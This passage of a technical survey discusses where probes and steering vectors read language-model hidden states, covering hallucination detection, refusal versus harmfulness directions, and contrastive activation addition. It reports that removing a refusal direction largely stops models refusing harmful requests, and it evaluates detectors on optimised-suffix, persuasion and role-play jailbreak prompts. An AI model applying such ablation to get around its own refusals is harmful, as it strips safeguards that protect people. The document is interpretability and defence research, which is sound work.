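| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.00 to +0.09 |

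The last exact answer token scored higher than all three alternatives in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in three. The gain was largest and most consistent for mathematics. For trivia, it was substantial in Mistral-7B-Instruct and close to zero in base Mistral.

The largest loss was in base Mistral on NLI, where the end of the question reached 0.88 and the exact answer 0.84. This result may not mean much, because the model's average probability for the exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.02 on the same task, or 0.98 if the score is reversed. Such an extreme value suggests a shortcut in the data, for example that one of the three possible labels was nearly always wrong and easy to recognise by its probability.

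Locating the exact answer tokens also helps simpler methods. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues found that the lowest raw output score (logit) had an AUROC of 0.63 when taken over all reply tokens and 0.75 when taken over only the exact answer tokens. For base Mistral, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens reached 0.85 without any training, slightly more than the probe's 0.84.

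A further experiment supports the view that a probe at the answer measures whether the individual answer is correct. The researchers sampled 30 replies to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be correct. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model mostly got right, but it rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. A probe at the last question token could not have done this, because it would have given all 30 replies the same score.

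### What the extraction step leaves out

Orgad and colleagues kept only the questions for which they could extract a valid short answer. They had good reason to exclude the rest, because if most unextractable replies are wrong, a probe could score well by recognising evasive replies. But a deployed detector still has to handle these replies. When each model extracted the answers from 1,000 of its own TriviaQA replies, it succeeded 95% to 99% of the time, so the problem is small for trivia. It may be larger for replies that hedge or give several candidates.

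The search for the reference answer is a more serious weakness. The procedure usually uses the reference answer to locate the exact answer tokens in a right reply to an open question, but uses Mistral to extract them from a wrong one. For example, if the search marks "Columbia" in right replies, while Mistral tends to copy out "Charleston, South Carolina" from wrong ones, the last exact answer token is the city in right replies and "Carolina" in wrong ones. A probe could then separate the two groups without any information about capitals. The researchers note that a language model could extract the answer from every reply, and say they chose the mixed procedure for efficiency.

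Later results suggest that this accounts for little of the probe's score. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract all the exact answers without seeing the reference, and a manual check found that it extracted 96.6% of them correctly. Their probe at the last exact answer token of base Llama 3 8B scored 0.776 on TriviaQA and 0.822 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 in the earlier study. They trained on 2,000 examples per dataset instead of 10,000, which could explain the lower TriviaQA score. They report detection scores only for this position, so their results do not confirm the gain over other positions.

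In deployment there is no reference answer, and the extractor has to work on every reply. If the answer comes from a fixed list of labels, a text search is enough. For open questions, using a second language model to find the answer may take far more compute than the probe, and when that model marks the wrong words, the probe reads the wrong hidden state. The method also assumes one short answer, but a summary may contain dozens of claims. Orgad and colleagues left such open-ended tasks for later work.

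### Learning which tokens to read

Without an extractor, a detector needs a rule for choosing tokens that works on any reply. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) lists five options for its HaluProbe framework: combine all tokens by a mean or maximum, read only the first, read only the last, classify every token separately, or classify overlapping windows of tokens. With the last two, one positive token or window flags the whole reply, so false alarms become more likely in longer replies, as with max pooling.

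Training can reduce this problem if it targets the tokens most likely to cause false alarms. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) does this with HaMI, a method based on multiple-instance learning, which is a technique for data in which only groups of items have labels. Here each reply is a group of tokens, and its label shows whether the reply is wrong but not which tokens reveal the error.

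A small network $f$ gives each hidden state a score. For each reply, HaMI keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, where $k$ is a tenth of the reply's length, rounded down, plus one. Let $T_{\text{wrong}}$ and $T_{\text{right}}$ be these tokens in a wrong and a correct reply. Training minimises

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_{\text{wrong}}} f(h_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_{\text{right}}} f(h_i)$$

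plus a penalty $(f(h_i) - f(h_{i-1}))^2$ that keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the wrong reply and 0.3 and 0.1 in the correct one, the first part of the loss is $1 - 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4$. To lower it, the network has to raise the top scores in wrong replies and push down the most suspicious-looking tokens in correct ones. With $k = 1$ this would be max pooling, with the maximum used in training as well as in scoring.

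Niu and colleagues compared HaMI with three fixed positions:

| Tokens read | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | Mistral-Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | Mistral-Nemo 12B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply token | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Token before the last | 0.878 | 0.778 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Last reply token | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Chosen by HaMI | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

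The last token was the best fixed choice in all four cases, and the first token was the worst. HaMI improved on the last token's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.030. These gains are small for a test set of about 400 questions, where a single AUROC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02. But comparing detectors on the same questions measures the difference between them more precisely, and HaMI did better in all four cases, so it probably has a real but modest advantage.

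The table's scores also appear to depend on more than the hidden states alone. Before training, the researchers multiplied each hidden state by a factor based on how well several sampled answers to the same question agree. Without this step, HaMI's score on TriviaQA with Llama falls from 0.897 to 0.854, a bigger change than any from switching between the last token and HaMI. All four rows appear to include the step, since even the last token scores higher than 0.854.

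Niu and colleagues did not test the exact answer tokens. They object to the extraction step because it makes detection depend on the quality of the extracting model. In their examples, the tokens HaMI selected were often the answer itself or close to it, so it may be selecting roughly the same positions without an extractor.

Their good results for the last token seem to conflict with those of Orgad and colleagues, who found that the last reply token in Mistral-7B-Instruct did worse than the end of the question on five of ten datasets. Reply length is a likely explanation. The replies in the HaMI comparison averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was usually close to the answer. After a longer explanation, the hidden state at the final full stop may contain much more about the last sentence than about the answer.

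### Evidence from the question and from the answer

A probe at "Columbia" might work because the hidden state reflects whether Columbia fits the question about South Carolina, or because the answer's wording resembles what the model tends to write when it is wrong. Luo and colleagues, who use this example, tried to separate these two explanations in 12 models and four question-answering datasets.

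They trained a probe on hidden states from the reply, then blocked attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question, here "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

Two further tests supported the division. When the researchers replaced the question's key words with those of another question, the probe's predictions changed much more often in the question-anchored group. When they removed the question and ran the model on the reply alone, the probe's output shifted strongly for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for the others. The pattern was the same whether the probe read the token before the exact answer, the last exact answer token or the last reply token.

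The question-anchored group had more correct answers and more questions about well-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the link between question and answer when the model has learned the fact, and from the reply's own wording when it hasn't. But the way they formed the groups could explain part of this pattern. If blocking the question makes the probe classify most answers as wrong, only answers it had classified as correct can change classification. Most of these are in fact correct, so the question-anchored group would be more accurate even if there were only one mechanism. The test with replaced key words used only correct answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the probe may already have classified some of them as wrong.

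Separating the two groups improved detection. Using a probe for each group, weighted by a third probe that estimates which group a case belongs to, raised the AUROC on TriviaQA in Llama 3 8B from 0.776 to 0.812. Training the model's attention from the answer to the question, and using the trained attention only for detection, raised it to 0.831. A single probe for all cases may therefore miss information even at the right token.

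### The first wrong token

In a wrong answer of several tokens, the model's uncertainty is often greatest at the beginning. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a book may spread probability over dozens of first names, but once it has generated one, the surname can be easy to predict. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) measured this using replies from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 in RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which annotators marked every unsupported passage.

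The entropy of the model's output probabilities at each token is high when many next tokens are plausible. It distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the same passage the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The passages had a median length of six to eight tokens, so most of their tokens were almost undetectable by this measure. The result for the first token also varied a lot between individual replies.

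This doesn't contradict the finding that the last exact answer token is better than the first, because Snel and Oh used output probabilities and did not test hidden states. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the next token, and the later tokens of a name are predictable even if the name is wrong. A hidden state at the end of the name can still contain information about the whole answer. A token's probabilities come from the hidden state one position earlier, so the signal for the first wrong token comes from the position just before the wrong passage. In the South Carolina reply, that position is the token "is", where a probe can only forecast an error.

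### Before, during and after generation

Before the reply begins, only the question is available, so the detector can only make a forecast. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured how much is lost by stopping there. Their detector is a small transformer that reads all tokens at one middle layer and combines them by attention pooling. They trained it once on the question alone and once on the question and the complete answer. The table gives the AUROC for both:

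| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.821 → 0.890 | 0.799 → 0.838 | 0.712 → 0.779 | 0.808 → 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 → 0.940 | 0.833 → 0.884 | 0.822 → 0.871 | 0.840 → 0.877 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.839 → 0.888 | 0.830 → 0.860 | 0.747 → 0.759 | 0.796 → 0.831 |

Adding the answer helped in all twelve cases, by 0.044 on average. The forecast is still useful because it is available before the model writes anything. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose sending doubtful questions straight to a stronger model. They report that dropping the 20% of TriviaQA questions with the lowest scores raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%. But they also list the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so the size of this benefit is unclear. They add that the detector detects the model's uncertainty and cannot find errors that the model learned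 from false training data.

The last question token is a reasonable choice for a forecast with a simple probe. When the researchers replaced their transformer with a simpler network on TriviaQA questions, using that token gave an AUROC 0.011 to 0.023 higher than mean or max pooling did. With a chat template, the last prompt token is also worth testing.

A detector can update its forecast as the model generates the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that the model answers with several steps of reasoning. The AUROC rose steadily as the detector read more of the answer, and was 4.9 points (0.049) higher with the full answer than with the first 5% of its tokens. For this model and dataset, the full answer improved on the question alone by almost exactly the same amount, so the first 5% probably added little information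 beyond the question. They trained the detector only on complete answers, and one trained on unfinished answers might do better early on.

A system that must stop a wrong statement before the user sees it can't wait for the last token. It can check the output entropy before each name or number, where the first wrong token is easiest to detect, and run a probe once the name or number is complete. This combination follows from the separate results, but none of these studies tested it.

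After generation, the last exact answer token is the best-supported choice for questions with one short answer, provided that extracting the answer is reliable and practical. If it isn't, the next option is a detector that learns which tokens to read. The last token of the reply does nearly as well when the reply is one short sentence, but it is a poor substitute when the reply is long and its single answer comes near the beginning.

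A good position does not guarantee that a probe works on new kinds of questions. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance, but they rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest output score among the exact answer tokens. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Transfer looked better in the other two studies, where HaMI lost at most 4.5% on unseen datasets and most of DRIFT's full-answer scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.93. But those studies used only question-answering datasets, while the ten datasets Orgad and colleagues used also include arithmetic, pronouns and film reviews. A correctness probe for arithmetic therefore needs arithmetic examples in its training data, even if it reads the right token.

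## Extracting refusal and harmfulness directions from the end of the prompt

Researchers usually look for a refusal direction at the end of the prompt because the reply starts from the hidden state at the last prompt token. They normally compute the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. But the model also refuses the harmful requests, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of both. The two don't always occur together, since a model may refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, or comply with a harmful one.

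### The search over template tokens and layers

Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests from public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They computed a difference-in-means direction at each post-instruction token and layer, then chose one by testing how each affected refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

Writing and judging a full reply for every test would have been slow, so they looked only at the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. Each model family tends to open its refusals in the same way. Llama 3, for example, usually starts with "I cannot", so they used the probability of the token "I". If $P$ is the total probability of the typical opening tokens, the refusal score is

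$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The score is 0 when $P$ is 0.5, about 2.2 when it is 0.9 and about −4.6 when it is 0.01.

For each candidate, the researchers measured three things:

- the average refusal score on harmful requests after removing the candidate from the hidden states
- the average refusal score on harmless requests after adding it
- how much removing it changed the first-token probabilities on harmless requests, measured as a KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

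They discarded candidates that did not raise the second score above 0, had a KL divergence of 0.1 or more, or came from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may just stand for the word "I". They then chose the remaining candidate that gave the lowest score on harmful requests.

The search chose these positions for the 13 models:

| Position | Token there | Models |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | last prompt token | Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B; Yi 34B; Gemma 7B; Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
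| −2 | the word "model" | Gemma 2B |
| −5 | the token that ends the user's message | Yi 6B; Llama 3 8B and 70B |

In three models, the best direction came from position −5, the first template token after the user's request. The template alone doesn't explain the choice of position, since Yi 6B and Yi 34B share a template but the search chose −5 for one and −1 for the other.

Unlike the hidden state at −1, the one at −5 does not have to predict the first word of the reply. Later tokens can still use information from the state at −5, but they can also get information directly from the request. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token attended mainly to the request.

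Adding the chosen direction to every token at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The effect of adding it varied in size between models. On the harmless validation requests, the average score after adding the direction was 7.68 for Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 99.9%. For Llama 3 70B, it was 0.13, or about 53%, which was barely enough to pass the filter.

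In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The direction may have caused the model to treat the request as harmful. But it may instead have caused the model to begin with "I am unable to", and the model then completed the sentence with danger, the usual reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Their search could not settle this because it selected directions by their effect on refusal, and a direction representing either harm or refusal could have that effect.

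### Requests that separate harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two properties in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first removed the post-instruction tokens, so the reply started right after the user's text. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. These tokens therefore help to produce refusals. But the models still refused most of the requests without them, so the last instruction token can also lead to a refusal. Removing the usual ending also makes the prompt unfamiliar, which may change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

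Next they compared the last instruction token with the last post-instruction token. At each position and layer, they computed two averages: one over harmful requests that the model refused, and one over harmless requests that it accepted. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. A hidden state $h$ gets the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

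In the earlier two-number example, the harmful average was (4, 2) and the harmless average was (1, 2). A request at (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and 0.71 with the second. Its score is 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, which is positive, so it belongs to the harmful group. A negative score would put it in the harmless group.

Refused harmful and accepted harmless requests can't show what the score measures, because harmfulness and refusal agree in both. The useful test cases are those where the model misbehaves:

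| Requests | Score if the position holds harmfulness | Score if it holds refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | positive | negative |
| Harmless, refused | negative | positive |

At the last instruction token, the average scores mostly followed the middle column in all three models. At the last post-instruction token, they followed the right-hand column. This second pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

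The researchers also averaged the score over all layers for individual requests to Llama 2. Harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative scores at the last instruction token. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests that it accepted had positive scores there.

### Steering with both directions

To check whether these positions matter for behaviour, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse them. The harmfulness direction worked best in layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best in layer 11, where it refused all of them. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

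In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the refusal direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the hidden states of refused requests and −0.14 with those of accepted requests. The low similarity between the two directions does not prove that they represent different concepts, because a model could encode the same concept differently at different tokens.

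A better test needs a task in which more perceived harm leads to a "yes" instead of a refusal. The researchers built one by adding a question after the request. With the request about the lights, the prompt would be "User wants to kill the lights in my room", followed by:

> Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'

"No" resembles the start of a refusal and "Certainly" the start of a helpful reply. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". If a direction makes the request seem more harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If it only pushes the model towards refusing, the answer should remain "No". This is what happened in Qwen2:

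| Request | Change to the hidden states | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | add the harmfulness direction | shifts from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | add the refusal direction | generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | subtract the refusal direction | tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | shifts from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | subtract the refusal direction | stays "Certainly" |

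The third row is the clearest evidence about the refusal direction. When that direction was subtracted, the model tended to say that a harmless request could cause harm. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made "No" even more likely. The result makes sense if the direction mainly controls whether the reply begins with a word like "No" or one like "Certainly". Other wordings of the question gave similar results, as did Llama 3.

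### Other differences between the two directions

The directions could also differ because the researchers computed them from different examples. The paper's appendix largely rules this out for the harmful side, where both averages mainly use harmful requests that the model refused, from the same two datasets. The harmlessness average uses harmless requests that the model accepted, but the appendix is less specific about the accepted requests at the last post-instruction token. Reading position is therefore probably the main difference in how the researchers computed the directions. However, the model refused every harmful example in these averages, so the labels alone don't separate harmfulness from refusal at either position.

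In the inverted question experiment, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all input tokens, including the template. Part of the contrast between the two directions' effects may therefore come from steering close to the point where the model produces its answer. The paper does not report the effect of adding the harmfulness direction to the template tokens too.

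A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took harmful-minus-harmless directions from positions between the token just before the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token, and added each direction to the tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last instruction token was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the reading position affects which concept a direction represents.

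The clustering results are less certain because some of the grouping at the last instruction token could reflect punctuation, as in the earlier example with question marks. The harmless requests that models refused came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words such as "strangle", and the two printed in the paper end in question marks. The accepted harmless group also included XSTest prompts, whereas the harmful requests printed in the paper are commands that end in a word or a full stop. Punctuation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because steering changed the model's answer about harm, and a direction that represented only question marks should not do that.

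The accepted harmful requests may also have differed between the two positions. According to the appendix, such requests are easier to find for the last instruction token, because models accept more of them without the template. Many could then come from AdvBench, which also supplied refused harmful requests for the average, so some of the similarity might reflect a shared source. Each request to Llama 2 seems to have been scored at both positions, in which case the scores for individual requests avoid this problem.

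In one of the paper's later experiments, the researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests, then compared the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests at the last post-instruction token. The models now accepted both groups, but the difference between the groups' average hidden states still worked as a refusal direction when added to other harmless requests. The hidden states at that token evidently hold more than the decision, because they keep some information that distinguishes the groups even when the decision is the same.

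Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. The three models they studied all have 7 to 8 billion parameters. They say that harmfulness and refusal could also be interleaved or encoded in other ways.

### A detector that reads the last instruction token

If the last instruction token encodes harmfulness even when the model fails to refuse, it should be useful for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages the similarity score over all layers and classifies a request as harmful if the result is positive. They computed the averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. For the detector, they added more varied harmful requests, including some that the model had accepted, because this improved the results.

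The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the hidden-state detector (listed first) with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. It includes only harmful requests that had been accepted by the model whose hidden states the detector reads.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an optimised string of text at the end | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
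| Harmful, rewritten to persuade | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a role-play or similar template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, in plain wording | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless, but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The hidden-state detector was better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and worse in three. Its advantage was large for persuasive prompts, although it still missed more than half of them in Llama 2. Its biggest failure was on template prompts in Qwen2, where it found only 53.5% and Llama Guard found 91.4%. (These templates are texts written around a request and have nothing to do with the chat template.)

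Results were worse on other datasets. On ToxicChat, the Qwen2 version classified 80.1% of safe and 34.0% of unsafe prompts correctly, compared with 92.6% and 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version flagged 72.7% of unsafe prompts but also almost two thirds of the safe ones. This tendency to flag too many prompts could explain some of its success on harmful requests in other datasets.

On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version found only 20% to 51% of the unsafe examples, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%. The results cover only unsafe examples, so they don't show whether false alarms also increased.

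These failures may come partly from how harmfulness varies by subject. The researchers computed one direction per category of harm in Qwen2, using a separate dataset sorted by type of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, while the average for the corresponding refusal direction was 0.89. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction changed the answer to the inverted question from "Certainly" to "No" for all requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed it for only 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories changed it for 52%. A detector built from a few kinds of harm can therefore miss others. The last instruction token contains more of the request's subject than a template token does, so part of this variation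 may reflect the topic rather than the kind of harm.

### What a direction from −5 represents

In Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues tested a refusal direction from the last post-instruction token, while Arditi and colleagues selected one from position −5. The finding that the refusal direction leaves judgements of harm unchanged may therefore not apply to the direction from −5, and both papers could be right about their own direction. Neither the position number nor the name is enough to identify the concept that a direction represents.

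The paper's appendix provides some evidence from intermediate positions. Zhao and colleagues calculated the similarity score at each position from two tokens before the last instruction token to the end of the prompt, averaging over layers 9 to 20. They counted a position as holding harmfulness if its scores were positive for harmful requests that the model accepted and negative for harmless requests that it refused. Only the last instruction token met this criterion in all three models. Their steering comparison in Llama 3 is consistent with this result, since steering was more effective at the last instruction token than at any of the template positions.

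Position −5 most plausibly holds a mixture of harmfulness and refusal information. It comes right after the complete request and before most of the template, so its hidden state can encode evidence of harmfulness that the tokens producing the refusal then use. This would explain why the direction extracted there affects refusal so strongly even though the reply is still several tokens away. But a strong effect on refusal does not show that the direction represents the decision to refuse, since adding the harmfulness direction produced a 94% refusal rate in the same model.

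A direct test would ask Llama 3 the inverted question while steering with directions extracted from the last instruction token, position −5 and position −1, using the same requests for all three. It would add each direction first to the request alone and then to the whole prompt. If the direction from −5 changes "No" to "Certainly" in both cases, it behaves like a harmfulness direction. If the answer stays "No" when that direction is added to the whole prompt, it behaves like a refusal direction. A result that depends on the steering strength or layer would suggest a mixture of the two.

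### A different selection rule chooses different positions

Arditi's search depends on the first word of the reply, which can be misleading. If the search treats "I" as the start of a refusal, it also counts "I can do that" as a refusal. Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC to select a direction without using output words.

COSMIC uses the same kind of candidates, one for each layer and each of the last five prompt positions. For each candidate, it compares average hidden states in four conditions: harmless requests, harmless requests with the direction added, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the direction removed. If the direction works, adding it should make harmless requests look like harmful ones inside the model, and removing it should do the reverse. The rule therefore chooses the candidate with the highest value of

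$$\cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average for harmless requests and $\bar b$ is the average for harmful ones. A plus sign means the direction has been added, and a minus sign means it has been removed. COSMIC compares the averages only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests are least similar before the direction is added or removed. Like Arditi's rule, it excludes late layers and candidates that change harmless prompts too much.

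The table shows the position and layer each rule chose. The last column combines COSMIC with a different way of applying the direction, which first sets each hidden state's component along the direction to the average for harmless requests.

| Model | Arditi's rule | COSMIC | COSMIC, other application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −5, layer 12 | −1, layer 11 | −1, layer 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5, layer 11 | −5, layer 10 | −2, layer 14 |
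| Llama 3.1 70B | −5, layer 25 | −5, layer 25 | −1, layer 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1, layer 15 | −1, layer 15 | −4, layer 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −3, layer 50 | −3, layer 49 | −1, layer 57 |
| Gemma 7B | −1, layer 14 | −4, layer 14 | −1, layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1, layer 23 | −2, layer 23 | −2, layer 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none found | −4, layer 0 | −2, layer 21 |

The first two rules gave the same position in only four of the seven models where both gave one, but their layers never differed by more than one. Steering performance was generally similar. This suggests that several template tokens in the same layer often have usable directions, and that small differences determine which one is selected. If so, the selected position is weak evidence of where the model "stores" refusal, especially since picking the best of many candidates on a limited set of prompts also depends partly on luck.

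A rule of this kind can also select a poor direction. For Gemma 2 27B, COSMIC selected a direction from layer 0 that caused almost no refusals. With the other application method, it selected one from position −2 in layer 21, and adding that direction produced a 76% refusal rate.

Siu and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to separate harmfulness from refusal at the template tokens. They instructed models to answer every prompt with the sentence "I can't fulfill that request". The model now refused harmful and harmless requests alike, so a difference between their averages could no longer come from whether it refused. They computed and selected directions under this instruction, then added them to harmless requests without it. The harmless requests that the models refused made up these shares:

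| Model | Direction from models that refuse everything | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1% | 69% |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, these directions worked almost as well as the usual ones. If the template tokens held only the decision to refuse, the directions should have been useless in every model. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as support for their view, because directions from two refused groups may not cause refusal effectively. That fits the drop in Qwen2.5 72B, but the first two rows suggest that in some models the template tokens still hold information about harmfulness. A model may also represent a refusal on safety grounds differently from one it was instructed to give.

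### Base and tuned versions of the same model

A base model has only learned to predict text, and later training turns it into a chat model that refuses harmful requests. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used Arditi's method to find the best refusal direction before and after this training:

| Model | Layer | Base | Supervised fine-tuning only | Final chat version |
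|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 13 | −1 | not tested | −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | −1 | not tested | −1 |

The three position numbers for Llama refer to different tokens. The best position seems to move towards the end of the prompt as training proceeds, but this may not mean that tuning taught the model to prepare refusals there. Base models have no official chat template, so the researchers gave base Llama a simple one that puts "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" on a new line after it. If the tokenizer splits this ending into a line break, "Assistant" and a colon, position −4 is the last token of the user's request. The search would then have chosen that token in the base model and a template token in the chat model.

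This would fit the results on harmfulness. Base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful test requests, so most of its harmful examples were probably not refusals, and the direction would mainly reflect harmfulness. The middle version comes from a separate project that fine-tuned the same base model with its own data and template, so it isn't a stage between the other two.

The position for the chat version, −1, also conflicts with the result from Siu and colleagues, who got −5 when they applied Arditi's rule to the same Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Both groups found layer 11. The two groups used different training requests, which may explain the different positions.

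Du and colleagues found a low cosine similarity between the base and tuned directions in Llama. Adding the base direction to the chat model made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding its own direction made it refuse all of them. The difference in reading position alone doesn't explain this gap, because the direction from the fine-tuned version also came from another position and caused 98% refusals. Transfer was also poor in the other families, where both directions came from −1. The base direction caused 9% refusals in Gemma 2 9B and 27% in Qwen, compared with 75% and 68% for the chat models' own directions. A direction from a base model is therefore a poor substitute for one from the chat model, even when the position number is the same.

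### Diffusion and reasoning models

The reasons for reading at the end of the prompt depend on causal attention and on a reply that starts right after the template. Diffusion language models usually lack causal attention, so each token can attend to tokens both before and after it. The hidden state at "kill" can then differ between the request about the lights and the one about the neighbour. These models also begin with a reply of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps.

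Researchers could therefore extract a harmfulness direction from any token of the request, and the last prompt token no longer has a special advantage. The hidden states of the prompt can also change as the model fills in the reply, so researchers have to choose a step as well as a token and a layer. Reading the prompt in the first step, when the whole reply is still masked, is closest to the usual method.

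Reasoning models generally keep causal attention, but the hidden state at −1 is used to predict the first token of the chain of thought, which may be the same whether or not the model will refuse. The decision may come later in the chain of thought, after the model has worked through the request. Boppana and colleagues' work on multiple-choice answers suggests a similar problem, because on hard questions the final answer became readable only gradually.

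One alternative is to average the hidden states over the notes before computing the difference in means. The average includes the point where the decision occurs, wherever that is, but it also reflects the wording of the notes. If notes on harmful requests often contain a phrase such as "this could be dangerous", the direction may partly detect that phrase. In long notes, averaging can also make a late change hard to see.

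To compare a direction taken from the end of the prompt fairly with one averaged over the last part of the model's reasoning notes, a researcher should compute both from the same requests and labels, and apply them to the same tokens at comparable strengths. The most informative test cases are requests where the notes first lean towards helping and the model then refuses, or the reverse. The prompt-end direction can reflect only what the model had computed before it began to reason. If the model makes its final decision while writing the notes, the average over their last part should track that decision better.

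## Extracting a direction from contrasting answers

The refusal and harmfulness directions come from comparing different requests. A researcher can instead compare two answers to the same request, so that the request's topic, wording and punctuation drop out of the difference. The answers may still differ in more than the intended behaviour.

### Two copies of one multiple-choice item

The best-known method of this kind is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. One of their behaviours is corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. In one item, the user wants to change the model so that it uses more slang, and asks whether it consents. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B declines. The method has four steps:

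1. Make two copies of the item, one ending in the answer letter A and the other in B.
2. Run the model on both and read the hidden state at the letter, at one layer.
3. Subtract the hidden state for the unwanted answer (B) from the one for the wanted answer (A).
4. Repeat this for hundreds of items and average the differences.

The result is a difference-in-means direction between the copies that end in the wanted letter and those that end in the unwanted one.

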